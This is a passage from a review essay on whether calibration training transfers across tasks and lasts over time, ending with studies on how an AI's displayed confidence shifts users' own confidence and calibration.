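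A warning of a line or two helped more here than the three pages of instructions did in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1981 experiment. One likely reason is that students could tell from the warning which way to change their numbers, while the invented records of Paul and Baruch mainly showed what good and bad calibration look like. Another is that the warning appeared on the test itself. Students did not have to remember a lesson from one subject and think of using it in another, so this was an easy test of transfer.

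### Petroleum engineers and the problem of recognition

Babadimas and colleagues set a harder test for 54 students and recent graduates of a petroleum engineering school in Adelaide. For each question, participants gave a range they were 80% sure contained the right figure. Everyone started with 30 general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, and the researchers then divided the participants into two groups with similar calibration.

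The trained group received a document with their own calibration curve, a comparison with other participants, a chart of their ranges beside the right answers, and encouragement to give wider ranges. Both groups then answered 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum engineering, such as how many times stiffer a certain sandstone is than coal.

Before training, 42% of the trained group's ranges contained the right answer. Afterward, about 60% did on general knowledge but only 50% on petroleum engineering. In the untrained group, around half of the ranges contained the right answer on all three tests.

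Whether the training carried over depends on the comparison. When the trained group moved to petroleum engineering, they kept about half of their improvement over their own first test. They scored very slightly lower than the untrained group, however, so by that comparison they kept none of it. The comparison with untrained people is usually safer because it allows for differences in difficulty between tests, but here the trained group had started slightly behind, which could hide a small benefit. Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that any transfer was incomplete.

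Babadimas and colleagues matched the two groups on their calibration in the first test instead of assigning people at random, which adds to the doubt. Unlike random assignment, matching doesn't make groups similar on average in characteristics other than the one matched, including those nobody has measured. In this study, 72% of the untrained group had already learned about calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group. People with and without this experience had similar calibration and improved by similar amounts, but a sample of 54 is too small to show that the experience made no difference.

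They also moved two people who failed a quiz on the training document into the untrained group. These people had probably not read the material, so moving them could make the training look better than it was. Bornstein and Zickafoose used a stronger method. They put students with similar calibration scores into sets of three, then randomly gave each member of a set a different version of the first page.

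The engineers gave wider ranges on the trivia questions but not on the petroleum questions, even though they were overconfident on both subjects and a habit of widening ranges should have helped with both. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that the engineers did not recognize that the skill applied. Research on analogies shows that people often know how to solve one problem but do not think to use the same solution on another with the same structure. The engineers may also think differently about their own field than about trivia.

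This explanation fits the success of Bornstein and Zickafoose's warnings, which nobody had to recognize as relevant. It is easy to test by reminding some trainees to use what they have learned. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* reports a similar step, in which people taught to plan by an AI tutor were asked questions meant to promote transfer before they started a new task. Babadimas and colleagues recommend giving such hints in future studies but did not try them.

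Another possibility is that widening a range takes some knowledge of the subject. Anyone can say 80% instead of 100%, but the engineer can't widen a range sensibly without some idea of which other figures are plausible.

### Tasks that are almost the same

If recognition were the only obstacle, training should carry over easily between tasks that look nearly identical. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) tested this with 443 people online. Participants looked at a grid of 49 letters for half a second, decided whether it contained more Xs or Os, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They did this 330 times, and about half the participants learned after each answer whether it was right. Everyone then made 150 similar judgments about grids of red and blue circles, without feedback.

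On the first task, which used letters, feedback did not improve discrimination, but it brought people's average confidence more in line with their ability. Among people who received feedback, those who were better at the task were also more confident (the correlation was 0.27). Among the others, ability and confidence were unrelated (0.006). The adjustment did not carry over to the second task, which used circles, where the two groups no longer differed (the correlations were 0.002 and −0.08).

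Perhaps this result arose because each person had learned how confident to be about letters, and that level was wrong for colors. A simple habit of lower confidence doesn't explain it well, and neither does a failure to recognize that the tasks were similar. People who had received feedback did carry something else over to the second task, where they still answered about 47 milliseconds faster than the others. Because the confidence ratings were not probabilities, the correlations show whether people who were better at the task were more confident, but not whether anyone was overconfident.

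*Enhancing Calibration* (Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues, 1986) found that knowledge of one's own mistakes can be even more specific. It studied how well readers' confidence predicts which texts they will do well on in a later test. The paper calls this "calibration of comprehension", but it is a form of discrimination and is usually close to zero.

An earlier experiment by Glenberg and Epstein suggests why. Music and physics students read texts about both subjects, and each group correctly expected to do better in its own field. Within a field, however, their confidence was almost unrelated to how they did on particular texts. Students with more expertise were no better at telling which texts they would do well on, and among the physics students, those with more expertise were worse at it. Glenberg and colleagues think readers base their confidence on how familiar the subject is rather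 than on how much they learned from the text. Familiarity works well for predicting whether they will do better in music or physics, but it doesn't help them predict which of two music texts they will do better on.

In three further experiments, Glenberg and colleagues gave readers a better cue. People read 16 short texts, answered one practice question on each, and rated how confident they were about a later test. Nobody told them whether their practice answers were right, but they could notice how easily the answers came. The later test had three questions on each text. One repeated the practice question, one tested a paraphrase of the same idea, and one tested a different idea.

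The first of these experiments used hard questions, and people's confidence predicted their results very little. The second used easier questions, and confidence predicted results on the repeated questions moderately well. For the paraphrased ideas, the correlation between confidence and results was only 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero, even though the paraphrase could have replaced the original sentence in the text without changing the meaning.

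The third experiment reworded the questions so that people could not answer by remembering the exact words. Confidence still predicted performance on the repeated questions better than on the paraphrased ones. It also predicted performance on questions about different ideas to some extent, which Glenberg and colleagues attributed to chance because it had not happened before.

In the second experiment, getting the practice question right only weakly predicted whether a person would get the paraphrase right (the correlation was 0.17). A sense of which answers are wrong can carry over only as far as the knowledge behind those answers does, so readers did not necessarily fail to use what they knew about themselves.

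Guessing also keeps these correlations low, as Glenberg and colleagues show with a simple model. A reader who knows the answer is always right and always confident. A reader who doesn't know it guesses right half the time and wrongly believes she knows it half the time. Even in this model, the correlation between confidence and accuracy can't rise above 0.5. Readers can therefore judge their own knowledge reasonably well and still show a weak correlation on two-option questions, though this doesn't explain why the results were so much worse for the paraphrased questions than for the repeated ones.

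### The dispute over perceptual training

Studies give little reason to think people can learn to spot their mistakes in subjects they have not practiced. However, in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) reported that people can. The researchers asked 61 people online to decide which of two images was brighter and rate their confidence from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high). Before and after training, participants also took memory tests in which they chose which of two images they had seen before.

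The training consisted of eight sessions of 270 brightness judgments each. Twenty-nine participants earned points after every 27 judgments according to how well their confidence matched their accuracy, measured as one minus the Brier score. The other 32 earned points for their performance on the visual task itself. The software adjusted the difficulty to keep accuracy near 75%, so better eyesight could not be mistaken for better self-knowledge.

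The first group's confidence scores improved on the brightness task and also on the memory task, which the group had never practiced. A statistical comparison favored equal improvement on the two tasks over unequal improvement by about ten to one. But participants could raise these scores without getting better at noticing mistakes.

The scoring rule treated the four ratings as probabilities of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. Someone who is right 75% of the time scores 0.64 on average if she always answers "2" (33%) and 0.81 if she always answers "3" (67%), although she gives every answer the same confidence in both cases. The trained participants became much more confident, and a habit of giving higher ratings would raise the score in any task with similar accuracy. The habit explanation therefore predicts that the overall score would transfer, except that these people had learned to use higher numbers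 instead of lower ones.

Confidence and discrimination could both affect the score, so Carpenter and colleagues also analyzed them separately. Their measure of discrimination, metacognitive efficiency, compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the person does the task itself. Efficiency rose in the trained group but not in the other group. The data were inconclusive on whether it rose by the same amount for memory as for vision. People who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. We might expect them to if both depended on a shared skill, but 29 people is a small group for such a test.

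In *Metacognitive Improvement*, Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) doubted that training had improved efficiency at all. They identified two other changes between the first session and the second.

The first session offered no rewards, while the training sessions did. Other research had found that the prospect of winning money makes people more confident whether or not they perform better. The comparison group also started earning points in the second session, but not for their confidence ratings. Rewarding the trained group's ratings could therefore have changed how they used the confidence scale, and this change could have lasted into the final session.

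The meaning of the scale also changed for the trained group. A pure guess between two options has a 50% chance of being right, so it makes sense to use "1" for a guess. From the second session, however, the trained group learned that "1" meant they were certain they had chosen wrongly. People seldom think this about an answer they have just given, so they would normally need only "3" and "4". The comparison group received no such explanation.

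These changes could clearly raise average confidence, but it is less clear that they could raise efficiency. Rouy and colleagues argue that people find it easier to use two ratings consistently than four, and that the boundary between high ratings is especially unstable, so merging the high ratings can make efficiency look better. Carpenter and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by simulating a general rise in confidence, which they found should lower efficiency. But their simulation shifted the ratings people had already given, so it may not show what happens when people start using the scale more consistently.

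The timing of the improvement favors Rouy and colleagues' account. Carpenter and colleagues had described a gradual rise in efficiency over the eight sessions, with its largest changes coming after those in confidence. When Rouy and colleagues reanalyzed the original data, they found that confidence had jumped between the last five judgments of the first session and the first five of the second. Efficiency also rose between those sessions. From the second session onward, the trained group did not improve significantly more than the comparison group.

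Rouy and colleagues then repeated the experiment with both problems removed, rewarding every session and using a scale from 50% to 100% throughout. They had registered their plan in advance, including a rule for when to stop recruiting. After 18 people had completed all ten sessions, efficiency had not improved. The data were about six times more likely if training had no effect than if it had one, which met the rule for stopping.

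The replication also has weaknesses. Rouy and colleagues recruited only a trained group and compared it with the original study's comparison group. Their analysis included only 18 of the 69 people who completed the first session. The new group's efficiency started somewhat higher than the original trained group's, which may have left less room for improvement.

The replication also measured participants' starting ability from their first confidence ratings in the main task, after they had received detailed instructions and practice with feedback. Anything useful they learned in those few minutes would have counted as part of their starting ability. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees showed that people can learn quickly, but fast learning is more likely to improve how people use the numbers than how well they sense which answers are wrong.

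Confidence scores did improve on the memory task, as originally reported, but a change in how people used the scale may explain the improvement. There is little support for the stronger claim that training in one subject makes people better at noticing their mistakes in another. Carpenter and colleagues could not show this when they examined discrimination by itself, and Rouy and colleagues found no improvement that could have carried over. Eighteen people are too few to rule out a small effect.

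A second experiment by Haddara and Rahnev makes a large effect of practice less likely. They analyzed data from 60 people who judged grids of letters 500 times a day for seven days. Those told after each answer whether it was right ended up no better at discrimination than those who weren't. The feedback didn't score their confidence, however, so the experiment doesn't directly test Carpenter and colleagues' method.

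Other kinds of training might do better. Rouy and colleagues mention a 2014 experiment by Baird and colleagues in which two weeks of meditation improved people's judgments about their own memory, although the paper's title calls the improvement "domain-specific". Rouy and colleagues also suggest showing people how long they took on their right and wrong answers. If slow answers are more often wrong in many subjects, people who learned to notice them might have a cue that works across subjects.

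## How long the training lasts

People can learn a correction such as "when I feel certain, say 85%" in minutes, but it is of little use if they have stopped using it a month later. To measure retention, researchers have to leave trained people without feedback for some time, then test them on new questions and compare them with similar people who had no training.

Few studies of calibration test whether improvement lasts long after training. Benson and Önkal measured improvement during the same four sessions in which people received feedback, and Kelly and Mandel usually retested their analysts within days of the course. Experiments with AI have also used short delays. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested people unaided in the next phase of the same experiment, and a study of one AI tutor tested retention after 24 hours.

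In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) object that one-shot experiments can't show whether a gain would last or whether the researchers had only cued better thinking for a moment. Someone who has just heard that most people are overconfident may well give lower confidence ratings for the rest of the afternoon, but that doesn't show whether she will still do so months later.

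### A retest after three months to a year

In 1980, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked the 24 people they had trained to take another test, and 16 agreed. Six had completed all 11 training sessions a year earlier, and the other ten had completed the three-session version three to six months earlier. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared the 16 with 13 untrained people, who had answered a job listing at the state employment office, and with eight calibration researchers, including themselves.

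Everyone answered 500 two-option questions and stated their confidence in each answer. They judged which of two places had more people (Las Vegas or Miami, for example), which of two cities was farther from a third, and which of two historical events came first. One trained and one untrained person seemed to have picked the nearer city instead of the farther, so the researchers excluded both people.

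| | Untrained (12) | Trained (15) | Calibration researchers (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average overconfidence (points) | 6 | −3 | −7 |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of those answers that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal: 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had less than half the calibration error of the untrained group. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy (the square root of the calibration error) was about 7 percentage points for trained people and 11 for untrained people. The difference was statistically significant, although the groups overlapped a good deal. The best untrained person had a calibration error of 0.0013, and the worst trained person 0.0176.

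Much of the difference came from answers that people called 100% certain. Untrained people claimed certainty more than twice as often and were wrong on 15% of those answers, compared with 4% for the trained group. By a rough calculation from the group averages, these answers add 0.0050 to the untrained group's calibration error (0.224 × 0.15²) and only 0.0002 to the trained group's, which would account for most of the gap. The trained group seems to have kept a habit of claiming certainty less often.

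The last row of the table measures how far people adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions:

sensitivity = (average confidence on easy questions − average confidence on hard questions) / (share right on easy questions − share right on hard questions)

A score of 1 means that confidence rises as much as accuracy does, and a score of 0 means that confidence doesn't rise at all. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wanted a measure of difficulty that didn't depend on how well the participants did, so they used the ratio between the two numbers behind each question. For example, a question comparing the populations of two cities is probably easy if one population is five times the other, and probably hard if the two are nearly equal. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff counted the half of the questions with the larger ratios as easy, and participants got 81% of those right, against 58% of the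 hard ones.

Months after training, trained people still had a better general level of confidence for this test, but they were no better than untrained people at noticing which questions called for more doubt. They scored 0.30 for sensitivity and untrained people scored 0.37, a difference that was not statistically significant. A score of 0.30 means that if accuracy differs by 24 points between easy and hard questions, confidence differs by only about 7 points.

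This also weakens the evidence on calibration itself, because it means each group's score depended on how hard the test was. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the trained group would do best on a test where they got 63% right, and the untrained group on one where they got 78% right. The trained group got 67% right in the retest, the same as in their last round of training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wrote that perhaps the trained group "were just lucky" to get a test about as hard as those they had practiced on.

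On an easier test, the habit the trained group retained might have made its calibration worse than the untrained group's. With a sensitivity of 0.30, each extra point of accuracy lowers overconfidence by 0.7 points. We estimate that if both groups had got 80% right, the trained group would have been underconfident by about 12 points and the untrained group by less than 2.

Caution is also warranted because the people who agreed to come back may have enjoyed the training more, or been better at it, than the eight who didn't. The researchers didn't assign people to the trained and untrained groups at random, and the two groups came from different places. They also asked the trained people, but not the untrained people, to be as well calibrated as possible. This request may have reminded the trained people of their training, and such reminders seem to matter, judging by the Australian engineers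 who failed to apply their training to petroleum questions.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported the trained people's results as one group, whether they were tested three months or a year after training. Trained people did better than untrained people on this test, but the comparison doesn't show how much of their original improvement they had lost.

### Researchers who overcorrected

The eight calibration researchers knew more of the answers than anyone else, and all of them knew that people tend to be overconfident. But every one of them was underconfident, so their calibration error did not differ significantly from the untrained group's.

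The researchers found the test easier, so some underconfidence would be normal, but they showed more than the hard-easy effect explains. The untrained group's sensitivity score implies that they would still have been overconfident by one or two points if their accuracy had risen to the researchers' 75%, whereas the researchers were underconfident by seven. Six of the eight researchers were slightly underconfident even on the hard questions. Five of the researchers put their confidence at 50%, the number for a pure guess, on 19% of the easy questions, and they got 65% of those right.

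Nobody had tested these researchers before they began to study calibration. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had older results from 19 employees of the Oregon Research Institute, a similar mix of psychologists, assistants and secretaries who knew nothing about calibration at the time. Those employees had been severely overconfident. The researchers' underconfidence therefore probably came from what they had read. They knew which way people err and tried hard to avoid it, but they could not learn from the literature how large a correction they personally needed.

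Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought that readers who knew about both overconfidence and overcorrection should be able to give well-calibrated answers, and they offered to score the first 40 who tried. Those readers would also know roughly how hard the test was, so they could score well on calibration just by giving the share of answers likely to be right as their confidence in every answer.

The researchers' sensitivity to difficulty was 0.60, significantly higher than that of either other group, and the least sensitive of them scored 0.45. Years of studying confidence may have made them more sensitive, or they may have been unusually sensitive before they started. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, who were both above average among the eight researchers, could not explain how they did it. They had considered a two-stage method, in which a person first notes how sure she feels and then lowers her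 confidence if the question looks hard, but neither had consciously used it. They doubted it would come naturally, because a question usually looks hard to people only when they already feel unsure of the answer.

Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on the research program that included the retest, conflicts with these figures. It states that the researchers were no more sensitive to differences in their knowledge than untrained people were, and that their lower confidence was a "technical correction", the most that anyone can get from reading about calibration. The 1980 report is the better guide to what happened because it gives the individual ranges and a significance test, but eight people are too few to settle whether expertise in calibration improves sensitivity.

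### A delayed test in medicine

Some more recent training studies have waited longer before retesting people, though usually to measure something other than calibration. In *The Efficacy of a Metacognitive Training Program in Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Bampa, Moraitou and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 45 people with memory problems that can precede dementia to ten weekly sessions of either metacognitive training or vocabulary and word exercises. They retested the participants immediately after the training, and again after three and six months.

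The metacognitive group learned about memory and attention, practiced strategies such as mental imagery, and answered questions about their performance after each homework exercise. In the tests, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4 and decided whether to count it towards their score. Each counted answer earned a point if it was right and lost a point if it was wrong.

Bampa and colleagues report benefits over the six months in people's decisions about which answers to count, their beliefs about their attention, and their use of strategies. Improvement in those decisions would be close to what we want from item-level learning. However, people can also avoid counting wrong answers by counting fewer answers overall, so counting fewer wrong answers need not mean they are better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

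The paper does not list calibration among the lasting gains, but the study was not a strong test of it. Bampa and colleagues divided average confidence on the four-point scale by the share of right answers and treated a result of 4 as perfect. By this measure, anyone who gets fewer than a quarter of the answers right counts as overconfident, even if they give every answer the lowest rating. The main analysis also included only 39 people, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 62. The results show that some effects of metacognitive training can last for months in this group of patients, but we can infer little from them about calibration training in general.

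### A tournament with constant scoring

The largest body of evidence on calibration over time comes from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored from 2011. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed the first three years, when 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date.

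The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams, and to receive training or not. The training was a one-hour online course that people took before their first forecast. It encouraged them to consider how often similar events had happened in the past, to average several opinions, and to use statistical models where they could. It also warned them about overconfidence and excessive caution. During the course, they took a short test in which they stated their confidence in each answer and then learned how accurate they had been.

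Moore and colleagues counted a forecast as right if the outcome that the person thought most likely was the one that occurred.

| | Average confidence | Forecasts that were right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training cut overconfidence by about half among people working alone. Roughly two thirds of that reduction came from lower confidence and one third from better forecasts. The reduction was about as large in teams but was not statistically significant. Both reductions were small in absolute terms, because even the untrained forecasters were much better calibrated than people in most laboratory studies.

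The benefit showed no sign of fading over a forecasting year of about nine months. Average confidence also stayed close to accuracy over the whole tournament. In the first month, average confidence was 59.0% and 57.0% of forecasts were right. In the last month of the third year, the figures were 76.4% and 76.1%. The questions changed, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show that people became better forecasters. But confidence and accuracy also rose together on individual questions, as the closing date approached and forecasters learned more.

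Random assignment makes it likely that the course caused the difference between trained and untrained forecasters. But all of them kept forecasting and received Brier scores, which the researchers updated whenever a question closed and displayed on a leaderboard. The tournament therefore shows what an hour of training adds over nine months for people who keep practicing and receiving scores. It can't show how much of the benefit would remain if the practice and scoring stopped.

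Moore and colleagues think that feedback may have been important because the scores could have helped trained people remember the course or check whether they were applying it properly. But scoring alone did not bring the untrained forecasters up to the level of the trained ones, and forecasters with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. If the scores mattered, they seem to have maintained calibration more than they improved it. Moore and colleagues also speculate that forgetting and learning from experience could have canceled each other out.

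The later years of the tournament don't show what a single hour of training does after two or three years either. Chang and colleagues, who studied all four years, explain that the organizers revised the course every year and kept returning forecasters in the same condition. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than untrained ones in every year, and were still ahead at the end of each year. However, Brier scores measure both calibration and discrimination, and part of the first-year gain came from trained people updating their forecasts more often, which is a useful habit but not a better sense of how much they know.

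*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports a similar result from a newer forecasting project. People randomly assigned to about 30 minutes of training afterwards made forecasts that were 0.56 standard deviations more accurate than those of people who had read popular articles about forecasting. But the training material stayed on the platform's menu, so forecasters could look at it again, and the result is for accuracy rather than calibration.

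### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who stay well calibrated for years. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) described forecasting programs in the United States and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature.

Weather forecasters' work provides nearly everything a person needs to correct her confidence. A forecaster who gives one probability of rain a day learns 365 outcomes a year, usually within a day or so. Someone using five or six confidence levels would need about half that many to notice that her 80% should be 65%. The events are also similar from month to month, so a correction that suited last month's forecasts will probably suit this month's. According to Perceptronics, personal feedback has improved the performance of both weather forecasters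 in the field and people in laboratories.

Political experts usually work without such feedback. Moore and colleagues cite a long-term study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of their co-authors, in which political experts were overconfident by 12 points on average and by more than 20 on long-term forecasts in their own fields. Comparing them with weather forecasters doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the experts also lacked training and rewards for accuracy, and the weather may be easier to predict than politics. Weather forecasters can also consult computer forecasts before they state a probability, which may partly explain their good calibration.

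Weather forecasters are well calibrated, but they get constant feedback, so they aren't evidence that the effects of a short course last. Their calibration today may come from last week's results rather than from anything they learned months ago. To find out how much calibration lasts without feedback, researchers would have to stop scoring a random half of a group of trained forecasters and test everyone again some months later.

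## How an AI's stated confidence changes the user's own

People who work with an AI system often see numbers showing its confidence in each prediction. Designers display these numbers so that users know when to trust the AI, but the numbers can also change how much users trust their own judgment.

Psychologists first found this effect between people. When two people do a task together and see each other's confidence, their average confidence becomes more similar, even if one of them is better at the task. Some of the similarity remains when they go back to working alone. Researchers call this confidence alignment and usually explain it as imitation. Li and colleagues tested whether people also imitate an AI's confidence.

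### Drifting towards the AI

Li and colleagues gave 270 participants eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and hours worked, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants also rated their confidence from 51% to 100%. An AI took part only in the second of the three stages. The researchers chose the questions for that stage so that the AI got 32 of the 40 right, and its average confidence was 80.4%, almost exactly its accuracy. Without help, participants were right about 64% of the time.

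In the second stage, participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's prediction for that question. The AI's confidence on one question could therefore affect only what people reported on later questions. (The university's own summary, NUS Computing's *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* (2025), describes the opposite order, which would make the result much less surprising.)

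Li and colleagues measured how far each person's average confidence was from the AI's 80.4%. This distance shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when people worked with the AI. It was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start once the AI was no longer involved, so about 70% of the shift remained. Some people who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, so the AI did not simply raise everyone's confidence. Accuracy stayed about the same in all three stages, so improvement at the task does not explain the change in confidence.

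Half the participants learned after each question whether they had been right. Their confidence moved 0.32 standard deviations towards the AI's, compared with 0.53 for the other participants. By the third stage, their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Outcome feedback is a poor way to teach calibration, but here it gave participants some evidence about their own accuracy, which was well below 80%.

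Participants' confidence moved towards the AI's in all three of the roles the AI played, with no significant difference between them. For some participants, the AI was an adviser whose prediction they could accept or reject. For others, it was a partner, and the computer adopted whichever answer was given with more confidence. The rest only watched the AI make the decisions.

The experiment's main weakness is that no participants completed the second stage without an AI. Confidence can change with practice, and Li and colleagues did not control for question difficulty. Most participants also started out less confident than the AI, so anything that raised their confidence would have looked like alignment. Confidence moved in both directions, which is only partial evidence against this explanation because people with unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to the average when tested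 again.

### Who gains and who loses

Aligning with an AI's confidence can improve or worsen a person's calibration, depending on how accurate and how confident the person already is. Li and colleagues distinguish four types of user. The table gives an invented example of each type, in which the person's confidence moves halfway towards the AI's confidence of 80%. The last column shows how many of the 270 participants were of each type in the second stage.

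| Type of user | Share right | Confidence | Gap between confidence and accuracy (points) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, more confident than the AI | 64% | 90% → 85% | 26 over → 21 over | 25 |
| Overconfident, less confident than the AI | 64% | 70% → 75% | 6 over → 11 over | 201 |
| Underconfident, more confident than the AI | 90% | 84% → 82% | 6 under → 8 under | 0 |
| Underconfident, less confident than the AI | 64% | 58% → 69% | 6 under → 5 over | 44 |

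Most participants were slightly overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward the AI's confidence took theirs further from their accuracy. The 25 who were more confident than the AI could become better calibrated by moving toward it. So could the 44 who were underconfident, as long as they didn't move too far. As her confidence rises, the person in the last row is better calibrated than she was at the start until she reaches 70%, where she is as overconfident as she used to be underconfident. At 80%, she would be overconfident by 16 points.

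These proportions depend on the AI. When a user's average confidence matches that of a well-calibrated AI, the user's overconfidence equals the difference in accuracy between them:

overconfidence after full alignment = AI's accuracy − user's accuracy

A better AI therefore makes alignment more harmful for the same user. If the AI were less accurate and less confident, more people would be in the top row and might benefit from it.

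Li and colleagues found the expected pattern within each type. Among the 201, people whose confidence was closer to the AI's had a larger expected calibration error (error and distance from the AI's confidence had a correlation of −0.80, after controlling for accuracy). This result is largely arithmetic, because an overconfident person who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate must become more overconfident. Li and colleagues also sorted people by their confidence during the second stage, when they had already seen the AI's, so the 201 are the people whom further alignment would harm. Some of them may have been no worse calibrated than before they saw the AI's confidence.

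Another result suggests that alignment also makes people's confidence less informative about their accuracy. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship almost disappeared in the second and third stages (0.06 and 0.03). This would happen if everyone's confidence moved towards the same number regardless of ability, although the original correlation was so weak that chance could explain much of the drop.

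Li and colleagues found that people with poorer calibration tended to make poorer use of an AI's advice. They counted under-reliance when a person started with a wrong answer, saw the AI's right one and still ended up wrong, and over-reliance when a person started with the right answer and ended up wrong after seeing the AI's mistake. Among the 90 people whom the AI advised, those with a larger calibration error showed more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.34) and less over-reliance (−0.23). Most of them were overconfident, so they rejected the AI's good and bad advice alike. Because the AI was right more often than they were, this caused more errors than it prevented, and their final answers were less accurate (−0.22).

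The link with accuracy was stronger (−0.43) when the computer automatically chose the more confident answer. The computer then chose an overconfident person's wrong answers over the AI's right ones, and nobody could correct the choice. Both results are simple correlations, so they don't show that miscalibration caused the mistakes. Someone who knows less about the task will tend to have both a larger calibration error and worse final answers.

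### Confidence in the final answer

People who received advice in Li and colleagues' experiment also reported their confidence in their final answer, after seeing the AI's prediction. Their average confidence was then 3 points from the AI's, compared with 8 points for their first answers. Much of this shift is sensible. Someone who adopts a well-calibrated AI's answer should also adopt its confidence, which is the best available guide to whether the answer is right.

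The AI's confidence on the question at hand affects the user's confidence, as does its average confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. The kind of explanation given with the advice made no difference.

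*The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* (Taudien, Fügener and colleagues, 2022) examines how people's confidence changes when they see an AI's answer with or without its certainty. In the study, 458 people online sorted 100 photographs into ten categories, such as different breeds of dog, and rated their certainty from 1 ("uncertain") to 4 ("certain"). One group worked alone, another saw the AI's suggestion, and a third also saw the AI's certainty on the same scale. The AI classified 77% of the images correctly.

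| Average certainty (1 to 4) | No AI | AI's suggestion | AI's suggestion and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2.96 | 3.23 | 2.88 |
| Right answers | 3.52 | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Difference | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

These averages follow from Taudien and colleagues' regression. Seeing only the AI's suggestion made people more certain, most of all when they were wrong, so their certainty became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The increase was also larger on difficult images. When people also saw the AI's certainty, they were less certain of their wrong answers than people who had no AI, and the difference in certainty between right and wrong answers grew to 0.67.

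Taudien and colleagues conclude that advice alone increases overconfidence and that showing the AI's certainty reduces this effect. The verbal scale makes the conclusion less secure, because a rating of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular share of right answers. The groups also got different mixtures of images wrong. An AI's advice corrects many of the mistakes people would make alone, but the remaining mistakes include cases where the user believed wrong advice, and people may well be more certain of those answers.

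An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that people who saw the AI's certainty accepted its suggestions less often, even when the suggestions were right.

While the AI was present, people could use its certainty to judge which answers to doubt. If they also learned from it to recognize difficult images themselves, their discrimination would stay better after the AI was removed. Taudien and colleagues did not test people without the AI afterwards, but the blood-cell experiment did.

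### One AI with three displays

In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were "blasts", immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They studied 40 labeled examples, then judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each. For the next 100 cells, they saw an AI's prediction after each judgment instead of the right answer. Finally, they judged new cells without feedback or AI, and a better Brier score raised their chance of a $4 bonus. The researchers told everyone that the AI was about 94% accurate and that half the cells in each phase were blasts.

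Everyone saw predictions from the same AI model, but the researchers displayed them in three ways, with 100 people in each group.

The first group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious, as the model was right far more often than they implied. It had learned to predict the average probability that skilled human annotators gave to each cell, so its probabilities reflected their doubts. Its calibration error was 0.036.

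For the second group, the researchers used a formula to push the probabilities further from 50% without changing which side of 50% they fell on. This reduced the model's calibration error to 0.005. For more than 80% of the cells, the new probability was at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw only the labels "blast" and "non-blast".

The table compares people's unaided judgments before and after they saw the AI's predictions.

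| | Cautious probabilities | Well-calibrated probabilities | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.067 → 0.067 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.206 → 0.159 | 0.208 → 0.216 | 0.214 → 0.215 |
| Slope (ideal: 1) | 0.29 → 0.55 | 0.28 → 0.28 | 0.29 → 0.33 |
| Discrimination | 0.058 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 0.047 → 0.052 |
| Right answers | 70% → 74% | 69% → 72% | 67% → 70% |

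Only the cautious display improved calibration. Calibration error fell by 0.021 more in the group that saw it than in the group that saw labels (95% interval 0.008 to 0.034). All three groups had the same practice and feedback, so practice alone can't explain the difference.

The slope measures over-extremity. If we ignore a small general bias towards or against calling cells blasts, it converts the odds a person states into the odds that turn out to be true:

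actual odds = (stated odds) ^ slope

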